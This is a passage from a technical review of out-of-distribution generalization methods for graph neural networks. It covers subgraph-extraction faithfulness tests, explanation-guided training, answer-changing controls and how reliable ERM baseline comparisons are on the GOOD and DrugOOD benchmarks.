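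In a linear approximation, this training shrinks the direction that separates the environments by a factor $\varepsilon$. For a final classifier with a penalty $\lambda$ on squared weights, this is equivalent to raising the penalty in that direction to $\lambda/\varepsilon^2$. Halving a feature, for example, leaves the feature in place but quadruples the penalty for using it. With no penalty on the weights, the classifier can undo the halving by doubling the feature's weight.

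On the concept shift in GOOD-Motif, SCARCE scored 69.6%, compared with 65.9% for the same encoder without the adversary and 53.0% for ERM. Gui and colleagues had reported 81.4% for ERM on the base version of this shift, so the network used here was weak. On six DrugOOD splits, with labels for 20% of the training molecules, SCARCE averaged 66.6, while the next best label-free method averaged 63.9.

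SCARCE assumes that the direction separating the environments is spurious. Yao, Xi and colleagues show in a simulation that shrinking this direction increases the error when it coincides with the one that predicts the label. With inferred environments, this could happen if the clusters separate molecules by functional group. A chemist can check whether known active groups are concentrated in a few clusters, but would miss a cause that nobody has identified.

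## Checking that the extracted subgraph is the right one

The extracted subgraph is supposed to explain the model's prediction. Good predictions on shifted graphs are weak evidence that the subgraph is the right one, because much of the gain over ERM in the earlier comparisons came from the architecture or from better training in general. A subgraph that looks right to a chemist is also weak evidence, because the classifier may be using something else. On synthetic graphs with a known motif, the first check is to compare the extracted subgraph with that motif. On real data, the user has to change parts of the graph and see how the predictions respond.

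### Overlap with a known motif

Few of DIR's top five edges on Spurious-Motif belonged to the motif, but Wu and colleagues report that four attention and pooling networks did worse. At $b = 0.9$, 19% of DIR's top-ranked edges were in the motif (the precision), compared with 12% to 15% for the other networks and about 5% for edges picked at random from an average test graph. DIR also had the highest accuracy in that experiment, so ranking first on accuracy did not mean that it had found the cause.

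Precision ignores the motif edges that the extractor missed. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, use a weighted intersection over union, which penalizes both kinds of mistake. Its usual formula is

$$\text{WIoU} = \frac{\sum_e \min(p_e, m_e)}{\sum_e \max(p_e, m_e)}$$

where $p_e$ is the extractor's score for edge $e$, and $m_e$ is 1 for motif edges and 0 for all others. An extractor that gives 0.5 to every edge of a graph with six motif edges and 30 others scores $3/21 = 0.14$. On Motif2, a version of GOOD-Motif whose test graphs have an unfamiliar type of base, GSAT and CIGA both scored around 0.25. Their test accuracies were 75% and 46%, so the same overlap can go with very different accuracy.

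The order in which edges are listed can distort the measured overlap when many edges have equal scores. Synthetic datasets usually list the motif's edges last, because the generator attaches the motif to a finished base. In the code that Azzolin and colleagues took over, ties sometimes returned the first edges, which made the overlap too low, and sometimes the last, which made it too high. They now shuffle the edges when loading each graph.

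Overlap also compares only edges. The node features inside a perfectly extracted house motif can still vary with the environment, and of 13 methods that Azzolin and colleagues reviewed, only two address this, including LECI.

### Changing one part and keeping the other

When the true motif is unknown, the user can still test whether the prediction depends on the extracted subgraph $R$ and nothing else. $R$ is sufficient if changing the rest of the graph does not change the prediction, and necessary if changing $R$ does. For example, if a model extracts a house motif attached to a tree, replacing the tree with a ladder should not change the prediction, but deleting edges of the house should.

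Azzolin and colleagues measure both properties as average changes in the model's output:

$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(G, G')\big], \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(G, G')\big]$$

Graphs drawn from $p_R$ keep $R$ and change the rest, while graphs drawn from $p_C$ change $R$ and keep the rest. The distance $d$ compares the model's class probabilities for $G$ and $G'$. A good subgraph has a low Suf and a high Nec. To make higher better for both, Azzolin and colleagues convert them to $e^{-\text{Suf}}$ and $1 - e^{-\text{Nec}}$ and call the harmonic mean faithfulness. Sufficiency alone is not enough, because an extractor that selects the whole graph leaves nothing to change and so gets a perfect sufficiency score without explaining anything.

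In their experiments, they change each graph eight times in each direction. For sufficiency, they delete random edges outside $R$, or replace everything outside $R$ with the corresponding part of another graph and join the two parts at random. They build these graphs explicitly instead of swapping vectors because the vectors may already mix information from the two parts.

The approach is useful only for models with a separate extractor. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if an ordinary GNN can tell all graphs apart, its only strictly faithful explanation is the entire graph.

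### What the score depends on

The result depends heavily on which changes the tester allows. These are the sufficiency scores on Motif2, from 0 to 100, with higher scores better:

| Graphs | Changes to the rest of the graph | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | replacement and deletion | 81 | 78 | 65 |
| Training distribution | deletion only | 82 | 84 | 73 |
| OOD | replacement and deletion | 83 | 76 | 85 |
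| OOD | deletion only | 88 | 79 | 86 |

CIGA ranks last on graphs from the training distribution and first on OOD graphs in the third row, although its lead there is well within the variation between runs. Its OOD accuracy was only 46%, so its predictions were stable but often wrong. Sufficiency does not measure accuracy, since a model that gave every graph the same label would have perfect sufficiency.

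Common measures of necessity have a different flaw. They don't penalize an extractor for selecting irrelevant edges. Suppose a tester deletes each selected edge with probability 0.3. If the model needs all six edges of a house, the chance of deleting at least one of them is $1 - 0.7^6 = 88\%$, whether the extractor selected only the house or also selected 24 tree edges. Deleting exactly two selected edges would always remove a house edge if only the house was selected, but would do so 37% of the time if the tree edges were selected too. Azzolin and colleagues therefore fix the number of deletions for the whole dataset. When they enlarged GSAT's selection from 30% to 90% of the edges, their necessity score fell from 54 to 34, while the older measure rose from 18 to 21.

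Deletion also creates graphs unlike any in the training set, and that alone may change the prediction. *GInX-Eval* (2023) notes that faithfulness scores based on removing parts of the graph have drawn criticism, although they are the most popular measures that don't require knowing the true motif.

### How the rest of the graph leaks in

A classifier that reads only $R$ should pass the sufficiency test automatically. In practice, Azzolin and colleagues identify four ways in which information from the rest of the graph reaches the prediction:

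- The extractor gives unwanted edges small weights instead of zero. If six house edges have weight 1 and 30 tree edges have weight 0.1, the tree still contributes a third of the total weight.
- The classifier receives node vectors that come from message passing on the complete graph, as in GREA and CIGA's default version.
- The readout combines the vectors of all nodes, including those outside $R$.
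- Some networks add a virtual node, connected to every other node, which passes information between the two parts.

Each leak has a remedy: weights of exactly 0 or 1, the original node features, a readout weighted by the extractor's scores, and no virtual node. Azzolin and colleagues added the missing remedies to existing models. These are some of the test scores and faithfulness scores on OOD graphs, averaged over five runs. CMNIST is the graph version of Colored MNIST in GOOD, and LBAPcore is a set of molecules split by assay:

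| Model | Motif2, score | Motif2, faithfulness | CMNIST, score | CMNIST, faithfulness | LBAPcore, score | LBAPcore, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 85 | 58 | 26 | 48 | 71 | 43 |
| LECI, weighted readout | 86 | 59 | 58 | 58 | 71 | 46 |
| LECI, all missing remedies | 79 | 55 | 75 | 61 | 59 | 21 |
| CIGA | 46 | 38 | 23 | 36 | 69 | 33 |
| CIGA, original features | 53 | 49 | 13 | 49 | 49 | 3 |
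| GSAT | 75 | 58 | 25 | 48 | 70 | 40 |
| GSAT, weights of 0 or 1 | 86 | 42 | 14 | 44 | 71 | 28 |

On CMNIST, closing the leaks almost tripled LECI's accuracy, an increase far larger than the variation between runs. The other results are mixed. Weights of exactly 0 or 1 are hard to train by gradient descent, and they lowered GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53% on Motif2 graphs from the training distribution.

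On LBAPcore, the remedies mostly lowered faithfulness. LECI and GSAT gave nearly the same score to every bond, so neither had isolated a subgraph, such as a functional group. An ordinary GIN without any invariance training scored 69.7, about the same as both. LECI and GSAT were probably working as ordinary GNNs, so forcing them to discard part of the molecule removed information they needed.

Closing every leak would still not guarantee sufficiency. The extractor reads the whole graph, so a change outside $R$ can make it select a different subgraph, which changes the prediction.

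### Why an unfaithful subgraph undoes the invariance argument

The invariance argument applies only if the classifier uses nothing but $G_c$. Even if the extractor finds $G_c$ exactly, a leak may let the tree influence the prediction. A new environment with different bases can then change the prediction while the house stays the same. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a model with a perfect extractor is invariant only if the extracted subgraph is also strictly sufficient, meaning that no change to the rest of the graph affects the output.

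They also bound the difference between the average probability that the model gives to the correct label on in-distribution graphs and on OOD graphs:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{id}[p(Y \mid G)] - \mathbb{E}_{ood}[p(Y \mid G)]\,\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \in \{id,\, ood\}} \big(k_1 \lambda^{t}_{topo} + k_2 \lambda^{t}_{feat} + \lambda^{t}_{suff}\big)\Big]$$

The terms $\lambda_{topo}$ and $\lambda_{feat}$ measure how far the extracted edges and features are from those of $G_c$, and $\lambda_{suff}$ is the Suf value defined above. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ limit how much the model's output can change when its input changes. A perfect extractor makes $\lambda_{topo}$ and $\lambda_{feat}$ zero but does not eliminate $\lambda_{suff}$.

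Strict sufficiency covers every conceivable change, including many that no real environment would produce, so a model can fail it and still behave well on the graphs a company will test. The proof of the bound treats the model's output on $R$ alone as the average of its outputs over all possible surroundings, which need not be true of a neural network. Also, a small difference between the two averages can mean that the model does equally badly on both.

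Some experimental evidence supports this. Across nine combinations of three models and three versions of GOOD-Motif, the difference was smaller where overlap and faithfulness were jointly higher, with a correlation of $-0.83$. Because all nine use GOOD-Motif, the result provides little evidence about molecules.

### A model that passes three checks and fails a fourth

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that many of these checks can miss. In its example, each graph has red and blue nodes, and the label is whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier sees only the selected node and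 predicts the label from its colour. The model is always right, but the subgraph it presents as the reason only encodes the label that the extractor has already worked out from the red and blue nodes.

Take a graph with four red nodes, three blue ones, and the green and violet nodes. The extractor selects the green node, and the prediction is "red":

| Change | Selected node | Prediction | Result |
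|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything except the green node | green | red | passes sufficiency |
| Delete random edges | green | red | passes sufficiency |
| Delete the green node | neither | 50% for each class | passes necessity |
| Delete two red nodes | violet | blue | fails sufficiency |

Deleting everything except the green node does not expose the error, because the model still predicts "red" when there are no red or blue nodes. The last change keeps the green node but reverses the prediction, so the green node cannot be the reason for it. Of the 128 ways to keep or delete the seven red and blue nodes, 29 reverse the prediction. An overlap test would also have exposed the error, but only to someone who knew that the red and blue nodes mattered.

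The training objectives do not rule this out. GSAT penalizes the amount of information it keeps, and a single node is the smallest possible selection. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that if every graph contains a distinct marker node for each class, such a code can reach the lowest possible risk for GSAT, CAL and three other methods. The extractor could choose the marker using a shortcut, and the selected subgraph would not show it.

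Their test, the extension sufficiency test (EST), tries many graphs $G'$ between the selected subgraph and the full graph, and records the largest change in the output:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d(G, G')$$

They then trained models in the normal way, tuned to select small subgraphs, and counted how often a change reversed the predicted class. SMGNN is another network with an extractor and a classifier:

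| Data | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by deleting the whole remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.0% |
| Coloured nodes | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | 27.7% |
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | 54.1% |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | 50.7% |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

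SMGNN classified most of the digits correctly while selecting background pixels. On MUTAG, GSAT selected single atoms that carry little information about the class instead of functional groups. Its result on sentences was perfect only because it selected the entire sentence.

A rejection does not prove that the model uses a code, because deleting part of the graph can also change the prediction of a model that doesn't use one. EST also doesn't detect irrelevant material in the selected subgraph, so a low rejection rate is informative only if the subgraph is small.

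### Correcting explanations during training

A user who finds that a model relies on the wrong nodes can try to correct it. In August 2026, Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, introduced XIGL, in which an expert marks the nodes the model should rely on. For each node $j$, XIGL computes $s_j$, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the node's features. The mark $e_j$ is 1 for a relevant node and 0 for an irrelevant one. Training minimizes

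$$\mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda \, \frac{\sum_j (1 - e_j)\, s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The fraction is the share of the model's squared sensitivity that falls on irrelevant nodes. If a graph has one shortcut node with $s = 3$ and one motif node with $s = 1$, it is 0.9. Without the denominator, the network could satisfy the penalty by becoming insensitive to every node.

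XIGL trains on a few marked graphs, selects more for the expert to mark, and repeats the process. One way to select them is to choose the graphs where the sensitivity is concentrated on the fewest nodes, since networks tend to learn simple shortcuts quickly and rely on them heavily.

The experiments used the known correct nodes in place of a human expert's answers. The first dataset had random graphs with two kinds of motif, and every training graph contained a node whose colour indicated the label. With all training graphs marked, average test accuracy over four GNN architectures rose from 55% to 73%. All four improved, but the size of the gain is very uncertain because the standard deviations over five runs were 18 to 21 points.

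On digits with coloured patches, GCN gained four points and GAT three, while GraphSAGE lost one. GIN had the largest reported gain, from 0.2% to 33.4%. The 0.2% may be a fraction that stands for 20%, because the patches have random colours in the test set and even a model that relied on them completely should score about 10%.

Marking fewer than 20% of the training graphs gave lower accuracy. Younesian and colleagues describe concentrated sensitivity as the most consistent way to select graphs, but averaged over the four architectures, it scored 59.3% on the coloured random graphs, compared with 59.9% for random selection. On the digits, concentrated sensitivity averaged 28.3% and random selection 28.0%. The experiments therefore support the corrections more than the method of choosing which graphs to correct.

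They also point out that correcting an explanation may not help if it does not reflect what the model uses. The expert also has to know which nodes are irrelevant, which is realistic for a hospital's metal token on an X-ray but much less so for a scaffold that may affect potency.

### Changes that should alter the answer

Sufficiency tests and most invariance training reward a model for ignoring changes, so a model can do well by ignoring too much. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, November 2026) shows how to detect this, using a task in which a conventional algorithm can verify every answer. The task is to find a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all nodes at the lowest total weight. The network labels each edge as in the tree or not, rather than classifying whole graphs.

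They made three kinds of change:

1. They attached a new subgraph by a single edge. This creates no cycle through the old edges, so all the old labels stay correct.
2. They attached a new subgraph by two edges and kept only cases in which an old label changed. The two edges close a cycle, and if its heaviest edge is an old one, that edge drops out of the tree.
3. They lowered the weight of an old edge enough to bring it into the tree, which pushes another edge out.

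Invariance training used only the first kind. Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer with several such objectives on graphs of 16 nodes and compared it with ERM:

| Measure | ERM | Invariance training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes when it should not (one-edge attachment) | 2.91% | 0.52–2.02% |
| Prediction changes when it should (two-edge attachment) | 97.6% | 66.0–79.0% |
| Prediction changes when it should (new weight) | 99.5% | 99.5–99.6% |

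Accuracy on unchanged graphs stayed the same, but the network became much less responsive to attached material, including material that changed the answer. A tester who used only the first and third changes would have missed this and concluded that the training had improved invariance without any drawback. Every attachment in training had left the answer unchanged, so ignoring attachments was an easy way to satisfy the objective. Even adding the altered graphs to the training set, with correct labels and no penalty, lowered the response to 76.9%.

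The tradeoff is avoidable on this task. When Dong and Qin ran the ERM-trained network separately on each part of the graph that a single node's removal cannot disconnect, the unwanted changes disappeared and the response to two-edge attachments was 98.1%. This works because whether an edge is in the tree depends only on the part that contains it, and few graph classification tasks can be divided this way. The second and third changes also differ in more than the attachment (the new connecting edges were unusually light, for example), so the experiment does not isolate what the network had learned to ignore.

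The same risk exists in graph classification, although Dong and Qin did not test it. When DIR or GREA keeps the label "active" for a functional group on a scaffold that would make the molecule inactive, a model that learns this error scores better on a sufficiency test. A corresponding control would use pairs of measured molecules that share the group but differ in scaffold and activity, and count how often the prediction changes correctly. Unlike a spanning tree, a difference in activity can't be verified by an algorithm, so the tester would need repeated measurements to confirm it.

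## Comparing a method with empirical risk minimization

A model that passes these checks may still predict no better than one trained by ERM. Comparing the two is difficult because ERM's score depends on the network, the amount of tuning, the graphs used to choose a checkpoint and the random seeds. Published scores for ERM on the same split have differed by more than most new methods gain over it.

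### A fair comparison

A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Give ERM and the new method the same network, with the same depth, width and readout.
2. Try the same number of settings for each. ERM also has settings worth searching, such as the learning rate, dropout and weight decay.
3. If the method has an extractor, train the same extractor and classifier by ERM alone as a second control.
4. Choose settings and checkpoints for both on the same validation graphs, and state whether those graphs come from the training distribution or a shifted one.
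5. Run both on the same ten or more seeds and report the difference for each seed.

Published comparisons often break the second rule. The search space listed for PrunE has 216 combinations: three target shares of edges, three values of $K$, six pairs of penalty weights, and two types and two depths of extractor network. On the datasets where PrunE's developers ran the other methods themselves, IRM and VREx had four settings each, and GSAT had three. A larger search tends to find a better setting regardless of the method's merits. Shen and colleagues compared MPHIL with other methods using the best settings from each method's original paper, which may not be the best for a different network.

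A comparison with ERM should also account for computing time. In the PrunE experiments, CIGA took 3.5 times as long as ERM to train on the base split of GOOD-Motif. In that time, a practitioner could train three ERM models and average their predictions.

The choice of validation graphs can affect the test score more than the choice of method. Gui and colleagues selected ERM's checkpoint once on held-out training-distribution graphs and once on shifted graphs. Selecting on shifted graphs gave a better test score on 18 of the 20 graph-level splits in GOOD. The largest difference, 18.5 points under the concept shift in size on GOOD-HIV, is about twice the largest gain over ERM that any method achieved on those splits. A comparison that selects ERM's checkpoint on training-distribution graphs and the new method's on shifted graphs could therefore show a large gain even if the new method is no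 better than ERM.

Seeds matter most on synthetic data. On the base split of GOOD-Motif, VREx beat ERM by 2.8 points, but the standard deviations over ten runs were 6.7 and 4.3, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. If two methods each have a standard deviation of five points, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.1 points with three seeds per method, and reliably detecting a two-point gain takes about 100 seeds per method.

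Pairing can reduce this number. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of the new method and ERM with seed $i$, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (a_i - b_i), \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Pairing helps only if the seed controls something that affects both methods alike, such as which graphs go into training and validation. Two different networks that start from the same seed have little else in common.

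Running more seeds does not show how the result would change with other test graphs. For molecules, researchers can estimate this by repeatedly resampling whole assays or scaffolds from the test set and recomputing the difference between the methods each time. Resampling single molecules would understate the uncertainty, because molecules from the same assay tend to be similarly easy or hard to classify.

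### WILDS, GDS and GOOD

Two benchmarks from 2021, WILDS and GDS, preceded GOOD. WILDS is a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts, and its molecular task is to predict the results of 128 assays for compounds whose scaffolds are absent from the training data. The GDS study compared well-known general methods and data augmentation on eight graph datasets. Gui and colleagues point out that it tested no methods designed for graphs and did not separate covariate from concept shift. They classify only its coloured digits as having a concept shift.

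GOOD-PCBA also covers 128 assays and has a scaffold split, so it gives an idea of how hard the WILDS task is. Only 1.4% of its labels are positive, and the score is average precision, which rewards ranking the rare active molecules near the top. Under a covariate shift in scaffold, ERM fell from 33.5 in distribution to 16.9. The seven other methods scored between 15.0 and 17.0, so none recovered a noticeable part of the drop.

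GOOD has 20 shifted splits for predictions about whole graphs, ten with covariate shift and ten with concept shift. Counting how often each method beat ERM on the shifted test graphs gives the following. The last column is the average difference from ERM over the 16 classification splits, ignoring that they use different measures:

| Method | Wins, covariate | Wins, concept | Total of 20 | Average difference |
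|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 7 | 6 | 13 | $-0.03$ |
| VREx | 5 | 7 | 12 | $+0.09$ |
| IRM | 4 | 4 | 8 | $-0.15$ |
| DIR | 0 | 3 | 3 | $-4.23$ |

VREx's 12 wins over ERM in 20 comparisons are no sign of an advantage, since a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. Many of the wins were also tiny, such as 0.09 points on the scaffold split of GOOD-PCBA and 0.12 under the concept shift in GOOD-Motif's bases. IRM's one large gain over ERM was on GOOD-SST2, a dataset of sentences represented as grammar trees, where it scored 77.5 and ERM scored 72.4 under a concept shift in sentence length.

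DIR's three wins all came under concept shift, two of them on GOOD-PCBA and the largest on GOOD-HIV:

| Shift in size on GOOD-HIV | ERM, in-distribution | ERM, OOD | DIR, in-distribution | DIR, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covariate | 83.7 | 59.9 | 80.5 | 57.1 |
| concept | 88.1 | 63.3 | 79.2 | 72.6 |

Under concept shift, DIR scores nine points below ERM on familiar graphs and nine points above it on shifted ones. DIR's 79.2 is close to ERM's 80.9 on a random split of this dataset, which suggests that DIR mostly did not use size to predict the label. In the covariate split, the training data contain no strong artificial link between size and label, so DIR has little to correct, and it scores about three points below ERM on both familiar and shifted graphs. Gui and colleagues attribute the difference to DIR recombining representations from the training graphs without creating new kinds of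 graphs.

### How much of the gap closes on molecules

A gain of one point means more if ERM is three points below the best achievable score than if it is 20 points below. The papers on CIGA and GALA report an oracle, so we can calculate what share of the gap each method closed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{ERM}}{\text{oracle} - \text{ERM}}$$

The first four rows below come from Chen and colleagues, and the rest from GALA's experiments. The scores are ROC-AUC for molecules and accuracy for digits. $K_i$ measures how tightly a compound binds to its target.

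| Data | Method | ERM | Method's score | Oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugOOD, assay | CIGAv2 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 85.6 | 10% |
| DrugOOD, scaffold | CIGAv2 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 84.7 | 5% |
| DrugOOD, size | CIGAv2 | 66.7 | 67.8 | 85.8 | 6% |
| Coloured digits | CIGAv2 | 14.0 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 64% |
| EC50, assay | GALA | 76.4 | 77.6 | 84.8 | 14% |
| EC50, scaffold | GALA | 64.6 | 66.3 | 82.7 | 10% |
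| EC50, size | GALA | 61.6 | 64.3 | 84.5 | 12% |
| $K_i$, assay | GALA | 74.6 | 77.9 | 91.1 | 20% |
| $K_i$, scaffold | GALA | 69.4 | 73.2 | 88.6 | 20% |
| $K_i$, size | GALA | 76.6 | 77.4 | 92.5 | 5% |
| Coloured digits | GALA | 21.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 | 103% |

On molecules, GALA and CIGAv2 each close at most 20% of the gap. On coloured digits, GALA closes all of it and CIGAv2 almost two thirds.

The digits are a much easier case, because the test images show the same ten digits as the training images and only the colours change, so a model that ignores colour can learn all it needs from the training images. For molecules, the oracle's training data contain information that no OOD method can get. They come from a random shuffle of all the molecules, so they include compounds from the same assays as the test compounds, or with the same scaffolds. From these the oracle can learn which groups block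 an assay's target protein, and even how many of the assay's compounds are active. A classifier trained without data from that assay cannot learn either, however well it separates $G_c$ from $G_s$.

The shuffle also changes the test set, which may make the test easier. A better reference would keep the shifted test molecules fixed, move some other molecules from the same assays into the training set, and train ERM on that set. The oracle is also not a strict upper limit, since CIGAv2 scored 64.5% on a set of tweets in graph form and the oracle scored 64.2%.

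CIGA's gains on molecules were also unreliable. When its developers reran it alongside GALA on the six EC50 and $K_i$ splits in the table, it scored below ERM on three, by 1.4 points on EC50 assay, 0.7 on $K_i$ assay and 2.2 on $K_i$ size. It beat ERM by 0.9 to 2.5 points on the other three.

That rerun included the control from the third step of the procedure, an extractor and classifier trained by ERM alone. Over the six splits, the averages were 70.5 for an ordinary GNN, 69.5 for the extractor trained by ERM, 70.8 for CIGA and 72.8 for GALA. The extractor alone had accounted for the whole gain on two-piece graphs with a strong $G_c$, but on molecules it lowers the average by about one point. GALA's training objective therefore adds 3.3 points over the same architecture trained by ERM, and GALA beats an ordinary GNN by 2.2. CIGA's objective adds 1.4 points, almost all of which offsets the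 loss from using the extractor.

### Why ERM's score keeps changing

The base split of GOOD-Motif appears in most of these papers, and the reported accuracy of ERM on it ranges from 60.9% to 68.7%. Other methods vary even more:

| Method | Gui and colleagues, 2022 | Shen and colleagues, 2025 | Qiu and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| IRM | 70.7 | 64.9 | 59.9 |
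| VREx | 71.5 | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| DIR | 61.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

These scores do not show ERM getting worse over time. The 60.9% in Shen and colleagues' table matches the score that LECI's developers reported in 2023 from three runs, and the table's IRM and VREx scores also match those from 2023. The 63.8% first appears in Qiu and colleagues' 2025 paper on IDG. *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Qiu, Zou and Wang, 2026) lists the same mean and standard deviation to the second decimal, so its score almost certainly did not come from a new run.

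All of the papers use GIN, though the details differ. Shen and colleagues, for example, describe a four-layer version with 128 numbers per node. But chance could explain much of the range in scores. The 63.8% is the average of three runs with a standard deviation of 10.4 points, which gives a standard error of 6.0 points. The 68.7% is the average of ten runs, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The 4.9-point difference between the two scores is smaller than its standard error.

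The choice of ERM baseline can reverse a conclusion. In the table of Shen and colleagues, CIGA scores 67.8%, which is 6.9 points above their ERM score but 0.9 points below the original ERM score of 68.7%. The methods with the largest gains beat both baselines. IDG exceeds the original score by 13.9 points, MPHIL by 7.6 and PrunE by 22.8.

On the EC50 assay split, ERM scores 76.4 in GALA's experiments, 67.4 in IDG's, 65.3 in MPHIL's and 64.9 in PrunE's. These scores span 11.5 points, while on the other two EC50 splits the same four papers differ by at most about four. GALA's score hardly changes (77.6 in its own experiments and 77.2 in MPHIL's), so its lead over ERM is 1.1 points in one paper and 12.0 in the other. Replacing ERM's 76.4 with 67.4 in the calculation above would raise GALA's share of the gap from 14% to 59%. The papers do not give enough detail to tell which baseline is right.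 But a low ERM score is easier to produce by accident than a high one, so a new method should at least be compared with the highest.

Copying scores between tables creates further errors. In the IDG ablation, Qiu and colleagues list ERM at 53.5% on the base split of GOOD-Motif, but their main table gives 53.5% for the size split and 63.8% for the base split. Measured against 63.8%, IDG's extractor without its norm term gains 12.3 points instead of 22.7.

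### The best results of 2025 and 2026

MPHIL and IDG are among the strongest recent methods on molecules. Each appears here with the ERM score from its own paper:

| Split | ERM | MPHIL | ERM | IDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-HIV, scaffold | 69.6 | 74.7 | 69.6 | 73.2 |
| GOOD-HIV, size | 59.2 | 66.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| IC50, scaffold | 67.5 | 68.6 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| IC50, size | 66.1 | 68.1 | 67.5 | 69.0 |
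| IC50, assay | 70.6 | 73.0 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| EC50, scaffold | 65.0 | 68.9 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| EC50, size | 65.2 | 68.1 | 65.1 | 68.0 |
| EC50, assay | 65.3 | 78.1 | 67.4 | 80.5 |

Both methods beat ERM on every row, which none of the older methods did on GOOD. The gains on GOOD-HIV are the most convincing, since ERM's scores there hardly vary between papers. If we take ERM's 80.9 on the random split as a rough oracle, the two methods close 33% to 45% of the gap, much more than CIGA or GALA did on DrugOOD.

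The IC50 gains are only one to two and a half points. On the scaffold split, ERM's 68.8 in one paper is higher than MPHIL's 68.6 in the other, so the gain is no larger than the difference between the two papers' ERM scores. Older methods also do worse here than in their own papers. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, GALA scored 0.03 points below ERM on IC50 assay, 1.2 below on IC50 scaffold, and 0.4 above on IC50 size. GALA may have scored lower because its settings were chosen for other data.

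PrunE beat ERM by 4.8 points on EC50 scaffold and 4.4 on EC50 size. On BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they enter the brain, it led by 2.2 points on the scaffold split and 3.3 on the size split. BBBP's scaffold test set has only 204 molecules, and on the size split PrunE's standard deviation was 5.4 points over four runs, so neither BBBP result is strong evidence that PrunE is better.

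### Changing the network instead

All of these comparisons hold the network fixed, and it is usually some form of GIN. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* asks what happens when the network changes and the training stays ordinary. It compares GIN with a virtual node, a network built only from attention, and GPS, a hybrid of the two approaches. Each GPS layer computes

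$$X^{\ell+1} = \text{MLP}\big(X_M^{\ell+1} + X_T^{\ell+1}\big)$$

where $X_M$ contains node vectors updated by message passing and $X_T$ contains node vectors updated by attention between every pair of nodes. MLP is a small ordinary network. Unlike message passing, attention can connect two distant nodes in one layer.

The tests used four covariate splits from GOOD: colour on the digits, length on the sentences, and base and size on GOOD-Motif. In the main comparison, GIN was also trained with CORAL, which makes feature statistics similar across environments, or DANN, which trains features so that the environment is hard to predict from them. GPS and the attention network used only ERM. GPS usually generalized better than GIN, and it was close behind the attention network where that network did best. This comparison deliberately breaks the rule about using the same network, and it shows that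 changing the network can help more than adding a special training objective. None of the four splits contains molecules or a concept shift, so the tests don't show whether GPS would also avoid a strong shortcut.

The study also uses two measures to help explain why accuracy changes. The maximum mean discrepancy is the distance between the network's final vectors for in-distribution graphs and those for OOD graphs. The silhouette score compares how close a graph's vector is to its own class with how close it is to other classes. Both are useful because a network can place in-distribution and OOD graphs in the same region and still fail to separate their classes.

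### Sharpness-aware training

Another alternative to finding an invariant subgraph is to make predictions less sensitive to small changes. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for parameters $w$ whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; \mathcal{L}(w + \delta)$$

The radius $\rho$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Qiu and colleagues argue that using a neighbourhood helps because test graphs very similar to training graphs often get a different prediction. In their experiments, test accuracy peaked and then fell during training while training accuracy kept rising. Over the same period, the smallest change needed to flip a prediction shrank. The choice of checkpoint also matters for ERM because test accuracy falls after its peak.

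Their method, E2A, perturbs graph vectors instead of the network's parameters:

1. Train an ordinary GNN by ERM, and train a generator to produce similar graph vectors for each class.
2. Sample a vector from the generator and change its code step by step to raise the energy $E = -\log \sum_c e^{S_c}$, where $S_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$. High energy means that no class has a high score.
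3. Fine-tune the model to give the altered vector its original label and an energy close to that of real training graphs.

E2A needs neither an extractor nor environment labels. It improved on ERM by up to 24.5 points on the size split of GOOD-Motif, which puts its accuracy at about 78%, compared with 73.2% for IDG and 71.4% for LECI. The size split has no shortcut to remove, so a method without an invariant subgraph can plausibly do well there. On the EC50 assay split, the gain was 12.7 points, but the baseline is unreliable.

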